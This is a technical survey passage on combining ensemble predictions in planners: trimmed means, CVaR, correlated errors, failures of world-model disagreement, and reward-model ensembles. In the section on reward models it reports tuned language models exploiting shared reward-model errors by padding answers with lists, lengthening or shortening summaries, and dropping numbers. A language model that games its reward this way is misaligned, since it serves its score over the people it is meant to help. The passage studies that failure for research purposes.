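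Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an outcome's probability more strongly. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise. But the proof requires tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but the Pareto does not. The bound applies only to the learned reward and does not guarantee that true utility improves.

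### Capping, trimming and medians

Several statistical methods limit the influence of extreme values. They work well when those values are errors, but most of them also remove true warnings. The next table shows four of these methods applied to the shared plans.

| Plan | Median | Mean without highest and lowest | Mean without highest | LCB (k = 1), predictions capped at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
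| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 13 | 12 | 10.3 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 12.5 | 9 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10.2 |

The median and the two-sided trimmed mean ignore the 21 for D, but they also ignore the 5 for C and rank C first. That ranking is right if the fifth member is faulty and wrong if it is the only one that correctly predicts a cliff. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) explains that a minority of observations with a fixed wrong value shifts the mean that the average estimates, but not the median. The median ignores a correct minority in the same way.

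*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tests the median in a robot controller that combines several proposed actions at each moment, some of them deliberately corrupted. In the 53,704 time steps with few enough corrupted proposals for the median's guarantee to hold, the median never left the range of the uncorrupted proposals. The mean left it in 81% to 93% of those steps.

Removing only the highest prediction before averaging protects against false gains and keeps the warnings from low predictions. For five members, this equals CVaR with α = 0.8. CVaR is therefore a one-sided trimmed mean, and lowering α trims more of the high predictions and gives each remaining warning more weight.

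Capping high predictions also leaves low predictions, which serve as warnings, unchanged. With a cap of 15, D's LCB rises from 9 to 10.2, so D ranks above A as it should, while C still scores 9. The cap must be at least as high as the returns of good plans, or the planner cannot tell them apart. Kwa and colleagues note a similar drawback for a stock-trading agent, since capping its rewards would remove its incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

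Capping losses is more dangerous, and the effect depends on how values beyond the limit are treated. One common estimator of the mean replaces them with zero, so a predicted return of −1,000 would count as 0. Kagrecha and colleagues instead move them to the nearest limit, so with limits of ±20 the same return would count as −20. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) adds that the zeroing method can change which option looks best when all rewards shift by the same constant.

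If the cap is high enough, the error probability of Kagrecha and colleagues' capped CVaR estimate falls exponentially with the number of samples. In the Pareto example, capping losses at 20 lowers the true CVaR only from 6.3 to 5.8. But with that cap, their error bound guarantees an error below 1 with 95% confidence only after more than three million returns, though fewer may be enough in practice. The right cap also depends on how heavy the tail is. Prashanth and colleagues assume a known bound on the tail's heaviness, and Kagrecha and colleagues prove that if such a bound is false, methods that rely on it can keep choosing wrongly however much data they have.

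The median of means divides the returns into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) uses it to estimate values from fixed datasets. For 95% confidence, the paper's theorem requires 30 blocks of at least two returns each, so the theorem doesn't apply to the averages of five ensemble members.

The median of means can also hide a rare disaster that all members predict correctly. Suppose a plan returns 15 with probability 99% and −1,000 with probability 1%, so its true mean is 4.85. With 60 returns in 30 blocks, disasters would have to appear in at least half the blocks to affect the median, so the estimate is practically always 15. The ordinary mean is also 15 in the 55% of samples that contain no disaster, but it falls below zero whenever one appears.

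## When disagreement fails to track error or danger

Disagreement is useful as a warning only if the members disagree where they are wrong. Suppose member i's prediction for a plan is

m(i) = T + b + e(i)

where T is the plan's true return, b is an error that all members share, and e(i) is the member's own error. The shared error moves every prediction by the same amount. The mean, the lowest prediction and the average of the lowest few therefore all move by b, while the spread and the variance stay the same. Every rule's score contains the whole of b, and no choice of k, w or α removes it.

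For example, suppose that plan F would truly return 5, but the members predict 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16.

| Rule | Plan F | Best of plans A to D |
|---|---|---|
| LCB (k = 1) | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Variance penalty (w = 0.25) | 14.9 | 11 |
| Worst member | 14 | 11 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 14.5 | 11 |

All four rules choose F. An LCB with k = 8 would rank F just below A, but it would also reject B, C and D. If all five members predicted 15 for F, no k would be large enough to rank it below A.

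A shared error does no harm if it is the same for every plan, because it doesn't change how the plans rank. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) uses this to explain why three world models planned about equally well in a navigation task, although one had twice the prediction error of another. In *Wrong Together* (2026), language models that simulated users in different countries shared 58% of their error variance, but 65% of this shared part was constant across countries, and that constant part would cancel in a comparison between countries. Shared errors do harm when they differ between plans, because a planner's search favours plans for which the shared error b is high.

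### What correlation does to a larger ensemble

Let σ² be the variance of one member's error across plans, and ρ the correlation between two members' errors on the same plan. In the formula above, ρ is the fraction of σ² that comes from b. The variance of the average prediction's error is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding members shrinks only the second term. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to panels of human or AI judges and converts it into an effective number of independent members:

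N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

| Correlation | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlated errors also make the spread misleading. In a large ensemble where the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.9, the average prediction is typically wrong by three times the spread.

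The worst-member rule also loses most of its protection. In the earlier example with one better plan among 300 others, the rule chose the better plan 97% of the time with five independent members. If the size of each member's errors stays the same, this falls to about 83% at ρ = 0.1 and about 1% at ρ = 0.5.

Cautious rules can still help if the spread tends to be large where the shared error b is large, for instance because both grow far from the data. A plan with a large b then gets a large penalty, even though the rule cannot measure b. This is partly how disagreement works in low-dimensional simulators, where it often tracks error. It is less certain that disagreement tracks error in world models that learn from images.

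### Small networks and shared parameters

A fault in the training data affects every member that learns from it. Members can also share errors because their networks are too small for the task. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) call this model inadequacy in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*. They fitted networks of three sizes to a wavy curve with 5,000 training points. The smaller networks could not fit the whole curve, and the variance of an ensemble of them did not show where they were wrong, even within the range of the data. More data would not help, because the members would agree on the best curve a network of that size can represent.

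When networks also predicted their own noise, the predicted noise did indicate where they were wrong. A network can lower its training loss by predicting high noise wherever it cannot predict the outcome accurately. MOPO's noise-based penalty can therefore detect errors that disagreement misses.

Members can also share parts of their networks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot whose disagreement serves as a reward penalty. Its five members are small output layers on one common network, so each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. The published model's average error one step ahead was 8.3 times its disagreement. One standard deviation should cover 68% of errors under a normal distribution, but the disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 to do so after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A single multiplier k therefore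 cannot suit both short and long plans.

But disagreement still ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. Some of this correlation comes from pooling early and late steps, since error and disagreement both grow with time, but disagreement also ranked errors better than the step number alone. A planner that compares plans of equal length could use this signal after tuning k for that length. Singh's tests cover one robot with one gait and did not include training a policy with the penalty.

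RWM-U's members also predict their own noise, but these predictions were useless. The training loss is the squared error of a randomly sampled prediction, which on average equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance. The members can therefore always lower the loss by predicting less noise, and the published model's noise estimate was 1,827 times smaller than its error.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

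Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied recurrent state-space models, the type of world model used by the Dreamer agents. Such a model keeps a learned summary of past images and actions, and repeatedly predicts the next summary to simulate the future. The researchers trained models on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task. Alongside each model, they trained five networks to predict the next summary, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed.

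From each run, Berger and colleagues chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state, which gave 500 samples per time step for each task and disagreement group. A decoder translated the predicted summaries into body positions, which they compared with the positions that the same actions produced in the simulator.

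The position error grew over rollouts from familiar starts while disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the error kept accumulating. The predictions were much better when each step began from a summary updated with a real image, so feeding predictions back into the model caused the error to build up.

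Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of familiar states towards which the model's predictions drift. After an unusual action, the real robot might stumble while the imagined one returns to its normal gait. The ensemble members agree about a normal gait because it is common in their training data. A trained agent's familiar states also tend to earn high rewards, and the models systematically overestimated rewards in a separate test with 1,000 random starting states per run. A planner would then calculate a high average reward and a small penalty for disagreement. NEUBAY's stopping rule also fails in this case.

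The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional projections of the rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe it as qualitative. Disagreement was also likely to fall somewhat because they chose the unfamiliar starting states for their extreme disagreement, and such states usually lead to less extreme ones. This selection effect would not explain why the error kept growing.

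The test also measured disagreement only one step at a time. One world model produced each rollout, and the five networks made one-step predictions from the states it visited. Five complete world models, each running its own rollout, might diverge and reveal more. In Singh's test, letting each member continue from its own predictions instead of the ensemble's average raised the share of errors within one spread from 4.6% to 33% after 100 steps, which is still far below 68%. If all the models' rollouts converge on the same rewarding behaviour, their returns could also agree and be wrong.

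### A slippery floor that lowers disagreement

Khan and Šiljak tested disagreement against physical error in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features produced by a fixed vision network. They used the Push-T task, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and, to measure errors in pixels, a separate network that estimates the block's position from the features.

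Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error one step ahead on ordinary rollouts. The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 as the model predicted further ahead from its own outputs. Disagreement kept growing, but it became a poor predictor of which rollouts were wrong.

They then changed the environment partway through 200 rollouts and compared each with an otherwise identical rollout without the change. The model made one-step predictions from the last three real images, so the change could appear in its input. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value without the change. The last column is the difference between the prediction and the observation that followed.

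| Change | Physical error | Disagreement | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The shove was unpredictable, so a disagreement ratio of 1.00 at that moment is unsurprising. But two steps later, when the displaced block was visible in the input images, the ratio had fallen to 0.74. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised it to 1.13. An alarm that went off in 5% of ordinary rollouts went off in only 2% of those with the slippery floor.

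Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictors' inputs. The predictors receive the pusher's velocity directly, but can infer the block's motion only by comparing images. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion from the images, the prediction error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. Replacing them with images from another rollout raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the older images but not the movement between images.

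In the training data, friction was always the same and the block normally moved only while the pusher touched it. The current image and the action therefore almost determined the next image, and learning about the block's movement would have done little to improve the predictions. A slippery floor shows up mainly in how the block moves. None of the predictors take this into account, so they all make the same mistake and their disagreement stays low.

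The problem is worse for a planner that scores imagined rollouts. If the floor changes after the image from which planning starts, the members receive the same inputs as they would without the change, so their predictions and the scores under all four rules are also the same.

The ensemble in this study had only three members, each trained for only about 5% as many update steps as the published DINO-WM predictor. Better-trained members might disagree by different amounts, but Khan and Šiljak confirmed that the published predictor also ignores the block's motion. They studied only one task, with deterministic physics. Training with varied friction would probably fix the slippery-floor case, but the same problem could arise with any other property that stayed constant in training.

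### Do rollouts really have an attractor?

Khan and Šiljak did not find the attractor that Berger and colleagues describe. Over 50 imagined steps on ordinary rollouts, disagreement rose roughly in a straight line instead of levelling off. But the two studies used different kinds of world model, and the sharpest fall in Berger and colleagues' results came from unfamiliar starting states. When Khan and Šiljak used unfamiliar action sequences, physical error by step 10 was 2.6 times as large as for ordinary actions, while disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower than for ordinary actions, which looks more like the pattern in *Biased Dreams*.

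Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found an intermediate result for five predictors that also used features from a fixed vision network. Their predictions moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the results did not meet all of Vakalis's preset criteria for an attractor. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in the predicted features when actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when actions were random.

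The attractor is therefore one possible explanation, but the evidence does not show that it applies to latent world models in general. There is more evidence that disagreement fails on unfamiliar inputs or long rollouts, because all three studies found some form of this failure. It isn't universal, though, since Vakalis found correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 in two other families of world models across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar states and actions.

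### Unpredictable plans and dangerous plans

Even if disagreement tracked prediction error perfectly, it might not track danger. A robot may be unable to predict how a curtain will move, even though touching the curtain is harmless. The robot can predict the position of a concrete pillar exactly, but should still avoid it.

Wang tested this in a simulated arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot used lidar to measure distances in 32 directions and could not observe the obstacles' velocities. A planner compared 50 ten-step action sequences by how close each would bring the robot to its goal and by a risk penalty weighted by λ. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

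| Risk penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the next state | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Short distance to the nearest obstacle | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| Short time until a predicted collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Collision probability from a trained network | 26 | 16 | 14 |

Penalising disagreement made collisions more common. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. Wang explains that obstacles are fairly predictable once the robot has seen them, whereas disagreement was often high in open space with little data. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open areas and into narrow passages.

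The increase from 26% to 34% is less certain than the fall to 1%, since each of the two higher rates has a margin of error of six or seven points. The comparison also favours the obstacle-based penalties. Without a risk penalty, the planner's objective did not include collisions, so the distance penalty was the first term that steered it away from obstacles. A planner whose predicted returns already included a penalty for crashing would avoid obstacles that its model predicted correctly, even if it maximised only the mean return. Penalising disagreement about those returns could also work differently from penalising disagreement about states.

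Wang limits the claim to tasks where the agent cannot observe everything and costs change suddenly, as in a collision. In fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics, uncertainty penalties "behave more sensibly". The experiments did not test camera images, and the distance and time penalties need task-specific sensors and rules.

### Repairs that work before the agent acts

One repair is to make the ensemble members less alike, which can change a plan's score before the agent acts. Singh compared RWM-U's design with five models trained separately from start to finish. At 100 steps, the separate models' spread was about twice as large relative to the error, but they were still overconfident. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total.

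Different architectures may reduce the correlation further, but they do not guarantee independence. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) sorted up to 58 epidemic forecasting models from many contributors into 20 clusters, one of which contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula above, those 14 count as about 1.1 independent models. Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied starting weights would not help in their case, because predictors cannot disagree about information that none of them use. They suggest giving the predictors the object's motion, or training them to infer properties such as friction from recent history.

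A planner can also penalise distance from the training data, which does not depend on disagreement. Vakalis found that adding such a measure to disagreement slightly improved the ranking of errors for the five predictors on fixed features, but the same formula slightly worsened it for the two other families of world models. Distance measured on a single image would also miss a change in friction, since a slippery floor can look the same as an ordinary one.

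A network trained on real outcomes can predict danger directly, before it happens. Wang's collision predictor was trained on about 50,000 state-action pairs, each labelled by whether a collision followed. It distinguished collisions from safe steps with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.60 for disagreement. But training such a network requires examples of failure, which may be unacceptable to collect in the real world. During planning, the network also depends on the states that the world model predicts. If an error shared across the ensemble places the imagined robot two metres from a pillar that the real robot would hit, the network will correctly classify the imagined position as safe but miss the real collision.

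### Checking predictions during execution

Observed prediction error can reveal a shared error that disagreement misses, because it compares the model with the world. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use it in a safety filter, which can override a robot's chosen action:

1. After each action, measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation.
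2. Set a radius that these errors should exceed only about 20% of the time. Enlarge it after an error that exceeds it, and shrink it gradually otherwise.
3. Predict the next state, and find the least safe state within that radius.
4. If this state is too unsafe, hand control to a backup policy.

Step 3 resembles the worst-member rule but takes the minimum over states near the prediction instead of over members. It can therefore include outcomes that no member predicts.

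In one simulation, a car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Ensemble disagreement barely changed, and the filter that relied on it did not stop the car from hitting an obstacle. The observed error, however, jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

The result was less one-sided for a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot. Their own filter completed the task more often. In tests on a real arm with delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

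Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive: it can respond to a new change only after an action has produced an unexpected result. It is cautious before the first step because it starts with its largest permitted radius, which they set from earlier runs. In the slippery zone, the car still had room to turn. If the first bad action had sent it over a cliff, the observed error would have come too late.

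## Experiments that compared the rules directly

A fair comparison of aggregation rules uses the same ensemble members and the same planner for every rule, and tunes each rule with equal effort. If the members or planners differ, one rule may score higher because its networks were better trained or because its planner generated better plans to choose from.

The rules are hard to tune equally because the worst-member rule has no constant, while the other three each have one. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good values of k for the LCB, and random variation between runs gives each measured score a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten scores will be 7.7 points too high on average. The LCB would then look clearly better than an equally good worst-member planner that was run only once. Rerunning the chosen value with new random seeds removes this bias.

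No published experiment seems to have compared all four rules under these conditions. Some of the tests described earlier changed only one thing at a time. Guo and colleagues varied k, Rigter and colleagues removed risk aversion from 1R2R, and Ghasemipour and colleagues changed the critics' targets. Other studies compared several rules on one ensemble, but they usually left out CVaR, and some of the most informative used reward models or value networks instead of world models.

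### Three visual world models and the same candidate plans

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, come closest to a controlled comparison for world models that learn from images. Their planner uses the cross-entropy method and looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a picture of the goal. They trained three copies of each model with different random seeds. Each copy's predicted distances are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidate plans, so a copy that measures distance on a larger scale can't dominate. The score is then

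Score = −(mean of the rescaled distances) − β × (their spread)

This is an LCB with k = β, and the rescaling means that β has no units.

To test how well each rule chooses a plan, apart from how the planner searches for one, they stopped the planner after its last round, drew 128 of its candidate plans and ran each one in the simulator. All the rules therefore chose from the same plans, whose outcomes had been measured. They repeated this for 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. The next table compares each rule with using a single copy of the model. The gain is a percentage of the gap in outcome between the plan the original model chose and the plan it would have chosen if it had known the true outcomes.

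| Rule | Better than a single copy | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (β = 0) | 16 of 18 | 2.2 |
| LCB, β = 0.5 | 14 of 18 | 2.1 |
| LCB, β = 1 | 12 of 18 | 1.6 |
| LCB, β = 2 | 11 of 18 | 0.7 |
| Median | 15 of 18 | 2.3 |
| Sum of ranks | 13 of 18 | 1.2 |

The rule gained less as it penalised disagreement more heavily. The study didn't include the worst-member rule or CVaR. With three members, the lowest prediction is always between 0.7 and 1.4 spreads below the mean, so the worst-member rule would probably have done about as well as the LCB with β = 1. CVaR with α up to 1/3 would have been identical to the worst-member rule.

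When the planner controlled the agent on the PushT task, the order reversed. It succeeded in 92.0% of scenes with β = 1, 90.8% with the mean, and 89.6% with a single copy. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues suggest that penalising disagreement helps during replanning. Another possible reason is that the rule now influenced the search itself, because it ranked 300 candidates in every round. In the first test, the 128 candidates came from a finished search, so a cautious rule could not steer the search away from plans that exploit the model's errors.

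The evidence for this reversal is weak, though. The difference between β = 1 and the mean is three scenes out of 250, on one task. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 8,500 scenes per rule, or fewer if both rules were tested on the same scenes.

Making the copies less alike appeared to matter more than the penalty. Copies that differed only in their random seed shared most of the errors that could change the choice of plan. For all six pairs of model and task, combining one copy from each of three training recipes gave a larger gain than combining three copies from one recipe, although no single difference was statistically significant. On the Wall task, the gain rose from 7.5 to 14.7. Using the extra compute on a single model did not help. Training one copy for three times as long made its choices worse, and searching three times as many plans with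 one copy on PushT left its success rate at 89.3%.

### The minimum, the mean and CVaR inside planners

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result for the worst-member rule. Its agent, MRS.Q, combines a world model with an ensemble of value networks, which estimate the return after each rollout ends. The planner uses the lowest estimate. Replacing the minimum with the mean only when scoring plans changed the normalised score as follows.

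| Benchmark | Change in score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | −0.33 | −0.42 to −0.19 |
| DeepMind Control | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | −0.19 | −0.21 to −0.18 |

The minimum was therefore much better on two benchmarks and slightly better on the other two. Taking the minimum of two randomly chosen networks instead of the whole ensemble lowered performance by 0.49 on Gym and 0.19 on HumanoidBench with hands, but made almost no difference on DeepMind Control. None of these tests includes an LCB that is as cautious on average as the minimum, so they can't show whether the minimum itself is a good rule or whether these planners just needed more pessimism. The ensemble members are also value networks, so the result may not carry over to disagreement between world models.

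CVaR has less direct evidence. In the test by Chowdhury and colleagues, CVaR with α = 0.25 did slightly worse than the mean with the same sampler. But that test involved only one model and did not include an LCB or the worst-member rule.

*Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), a small study, compared an LCB, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, ensembles did best, the LCB helped to varying degrees, and dropout generally did not help. This ranking doesn't show which aggregation rule to apply to an ensemble, because an ensemble produces uncertainty estimates and an LCB is one way to use them.

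### Six penalties from the same ensembles

The most thorough comparison of penalties for offline reinforcement learning is older. In 2021, Lu, Ball and colleagues calculated six measures of uncertainty from the same ensembles, whose members each predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward:

- **Standard deviation:** the standard deviation of the members' pooled prediction, which includes both their disagreement and the noise they predict.
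- **Variance:** the square of that standard deviation.
- **Maximum aleatoric:** the largest noise level that any member predicts, as in MOPO.
- **Maximum pairwise difference:** the largest distance between two members' predictions, as in MOReL.
- **Log-likelihood variance:** how much the members differ in the log-probability they give to a next state drawn from one of them.
- **Leave-one-out divergence:** the KL divergence between one member's prediction and the combined prediction of the others.

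The next table extends the earlier rank correlations between the standard deviation and true prediction error to the other five measures. "New data" came from policies that the models had not trained on, and "exploitative" refers to the paths of exploitative policies.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, new data | Hopper, new data | HalfCheetah, exploitative | Hopper, exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
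| Variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Maximum aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The two measures at the bottom depend on the exact shape of each member's predicted distribution, and they were nearly useless on HalfCheetah. The other four performed similarly, and the standard deviation was first or tied for first in every column.

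Rank correlation can hardly separate the standard deviation from the variance, because squaring positive numbers does not change their order. Linear correlation can, and it was 0.03 higher for the variance on new data from both robots. On exploitative paths, it was 0.03 lower for the variance on HalfCheetah and the same for both penalties on Hopper. These tests used squared error, which should favour the variance, so the results give little reason to prefer either penalty as a measure of error.

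The choice mattered more when Lu, Ball and colleagues trained policies. The variance never gave a high score on Hopper but was clearly better than the standard deviation on HalfCheetah. They suggest that the distribution of the penalties matters as well as their accuracy. On exploitative Hopper paths, the kurtosis of the penalties, which is high when a few extreme values dominate, was 25 for the variance and 9 for the standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, it was 8.8 and 3.2. A variance penalty is therefore concentrated on a few steps and leaves the others almost unpenalised, which may suit HalfCheetah better because its episodes don't end early if the robot falls.

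Adding members made the two measures based on a maximum unstable, so a penalty weight tuned for a small ensemble may not suit a larger one. Adding members similarly changes how cautious the worst-member rule is. The standard deviation and variance changed much less. The best ensemble size for detecting errors depended on the robot, the data and the measure.

The tests also help explain why longer rollouts can work. Large errors often came in short spikes, and the model could become accurate again afterwards. The standard deviation detected the largest 5% of errors with an AUC of 0.91. It was worse at detecting the 5% of states furthest from the data (AUC 0.83), but the models predicted some of those states accurately. A large penalty can therefore discourage the policy from taking steps where the model fails, while the rollout continues through unfamiliar states that the model predicts well.

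This study compared penalties on the reward at each step, so its comparison of standard deviation with variance is a per-step version of comparing the LCB with the variance penalty. It did not test the lowest predicted return or CVaR, and it used only deterministic environments.

Lu, Ball and colleagues also found differences between published methods and their code. MOReL's code had no HALT state, although its theory relies on one, and the reward function appeared to be written by hand instead of learned. These differences make MOReL's higher scores than MOPO's even weaker evidence for a cut-off.

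### Reward models in place of world models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they search for answers that a learned reward model rates highly. The answers correspond to plans, and several reward models can form an ensemble. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is selected, much like a single round of a sampling planner. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to write high-scoring answers.

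Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the worst-member rule and the variance penalty on the same five reward models. In place of costly human judgement, they used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to label pairs of answers for training the ensemble and later to measure the true quality of the results. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

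In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under either cautious rule.

The final answers were still about equally good. In tests with noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, the answer chosen by the mean beat a single model's choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the worst-member rule and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

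The rules differed more under reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and very small reward models, policies trained on the ensemble mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model. Policies trained with the worst-member rule won 57.9%, and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. These percentages varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single reward model was used for the comparison, so the two cautious rules were effectively tied.

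The variance penalty limited how far the policy moved towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. When training maximised the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models rose to about 2.5 times its initial value. With the penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules reduced the eventual fall in true reward, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the original. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The KL penalty complements the cautious rules because it can limit movement into areas where all five reward models are wrong.

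Most reasonable weights on the variance worked well. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member made little difference.

### Helping or Herding?

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about caution. They compared the mean, the median, an LCB with k = 1 and the worst-member rule on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries that agree with the source. Two of the tasks used human preferences.

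They also varied how they built the ensemble. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The five members of an ensemble could either share one pretrained model or each come from a different one.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers.

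In best-of-n sampling for the Reddit task, the chosen summaries beat those from the original language model at these rates, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of aggregation rule made less difference. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the worst-member rule performed worse than the others overall. The LCB and the worst-member rule slightly outperformed the mean only for the smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

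These results are compatible with those of Coste and colleagues. Caution matters more when the reward models are weak or the search is intense. Eisenstein and colleagues used larger reward models than Coste and colleagues did, and compared at most 64 answers instead of 12,500. In both studies, the rules also performed similarly in best-of-n sampling.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out a problem with the worst-member rule. Training on pairs of answers determines only the difference between their rewards, so each reward model can add any constant to the rewards of all answers to the same question. This does not change how the mean ranks the answers, but it can change how the minimum ranks them. If member 5 rated every plan from A to D 20 points lower, it would always give the lowest prediction, and the other four members would have no influence. Plan B would then rank above A, although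 the worst-member rule ranks A above B without this shift. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each model to keep its average reward near zero. World models that measure distance in their own learned features can have a similar problem, which rescaling can reduce.

Ensembles did not prevent five kinds of exploitation that all members rewarded. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Training for factual agreement made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, both of which make errors easier to avoid. The ensembles in these tests used the mean, but the other rules would not remove a fully shared error either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared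 bias grows, the tuned policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

Barla and colleagues compared per-step and whole-plan pessimism in a small experiment. Their worst-case rule uses the lowest probability that any of their tuned language models assigns to an answer. They applied the rule either to the complete answer or separately to each token (a word fragment). On a Llama model, the whole-answer version had the highest win rate, but the per-token version was much faster and offered the best trade-off.

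### Tuning can matter more than the rule

Lu, Ball and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by using an automatic search to choose the penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of ensemble members for each of twelve D4RL datasets. The search selected the standard deviation on six datasets, the variance on three and MOPO's maximum aleatoric penalty on three. The tuned policies scored 65.2 on average, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code.

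Much of this gain did not come from the type of penalty. On the three datasets for which the search kept MOPO's penalty, the average score still rose from 53 to 100. The largest increase was on a mix of moderate and expert Hopper data, from 24.9 to 105.8. For that dataset, the search chose a penalty weight of 39, rollouts of 43 steps and 12 ensemble members. MOPO usually uses a weight of 1 or 5, rollouts of 1 or 5 steps and 7 members.

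They also tested the standard deviation with the same settings on every dataset: ten members, rollouts of 20 steps, and a weight that adjusted itself to keep the average penalty near a fixed target. The average score was 49.0. Choosing the better of two such settings for each dataset raised it to 57.8, but the choice relied on scores from the real environment, which would not be available in a truly offline problem. The full search also took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset.

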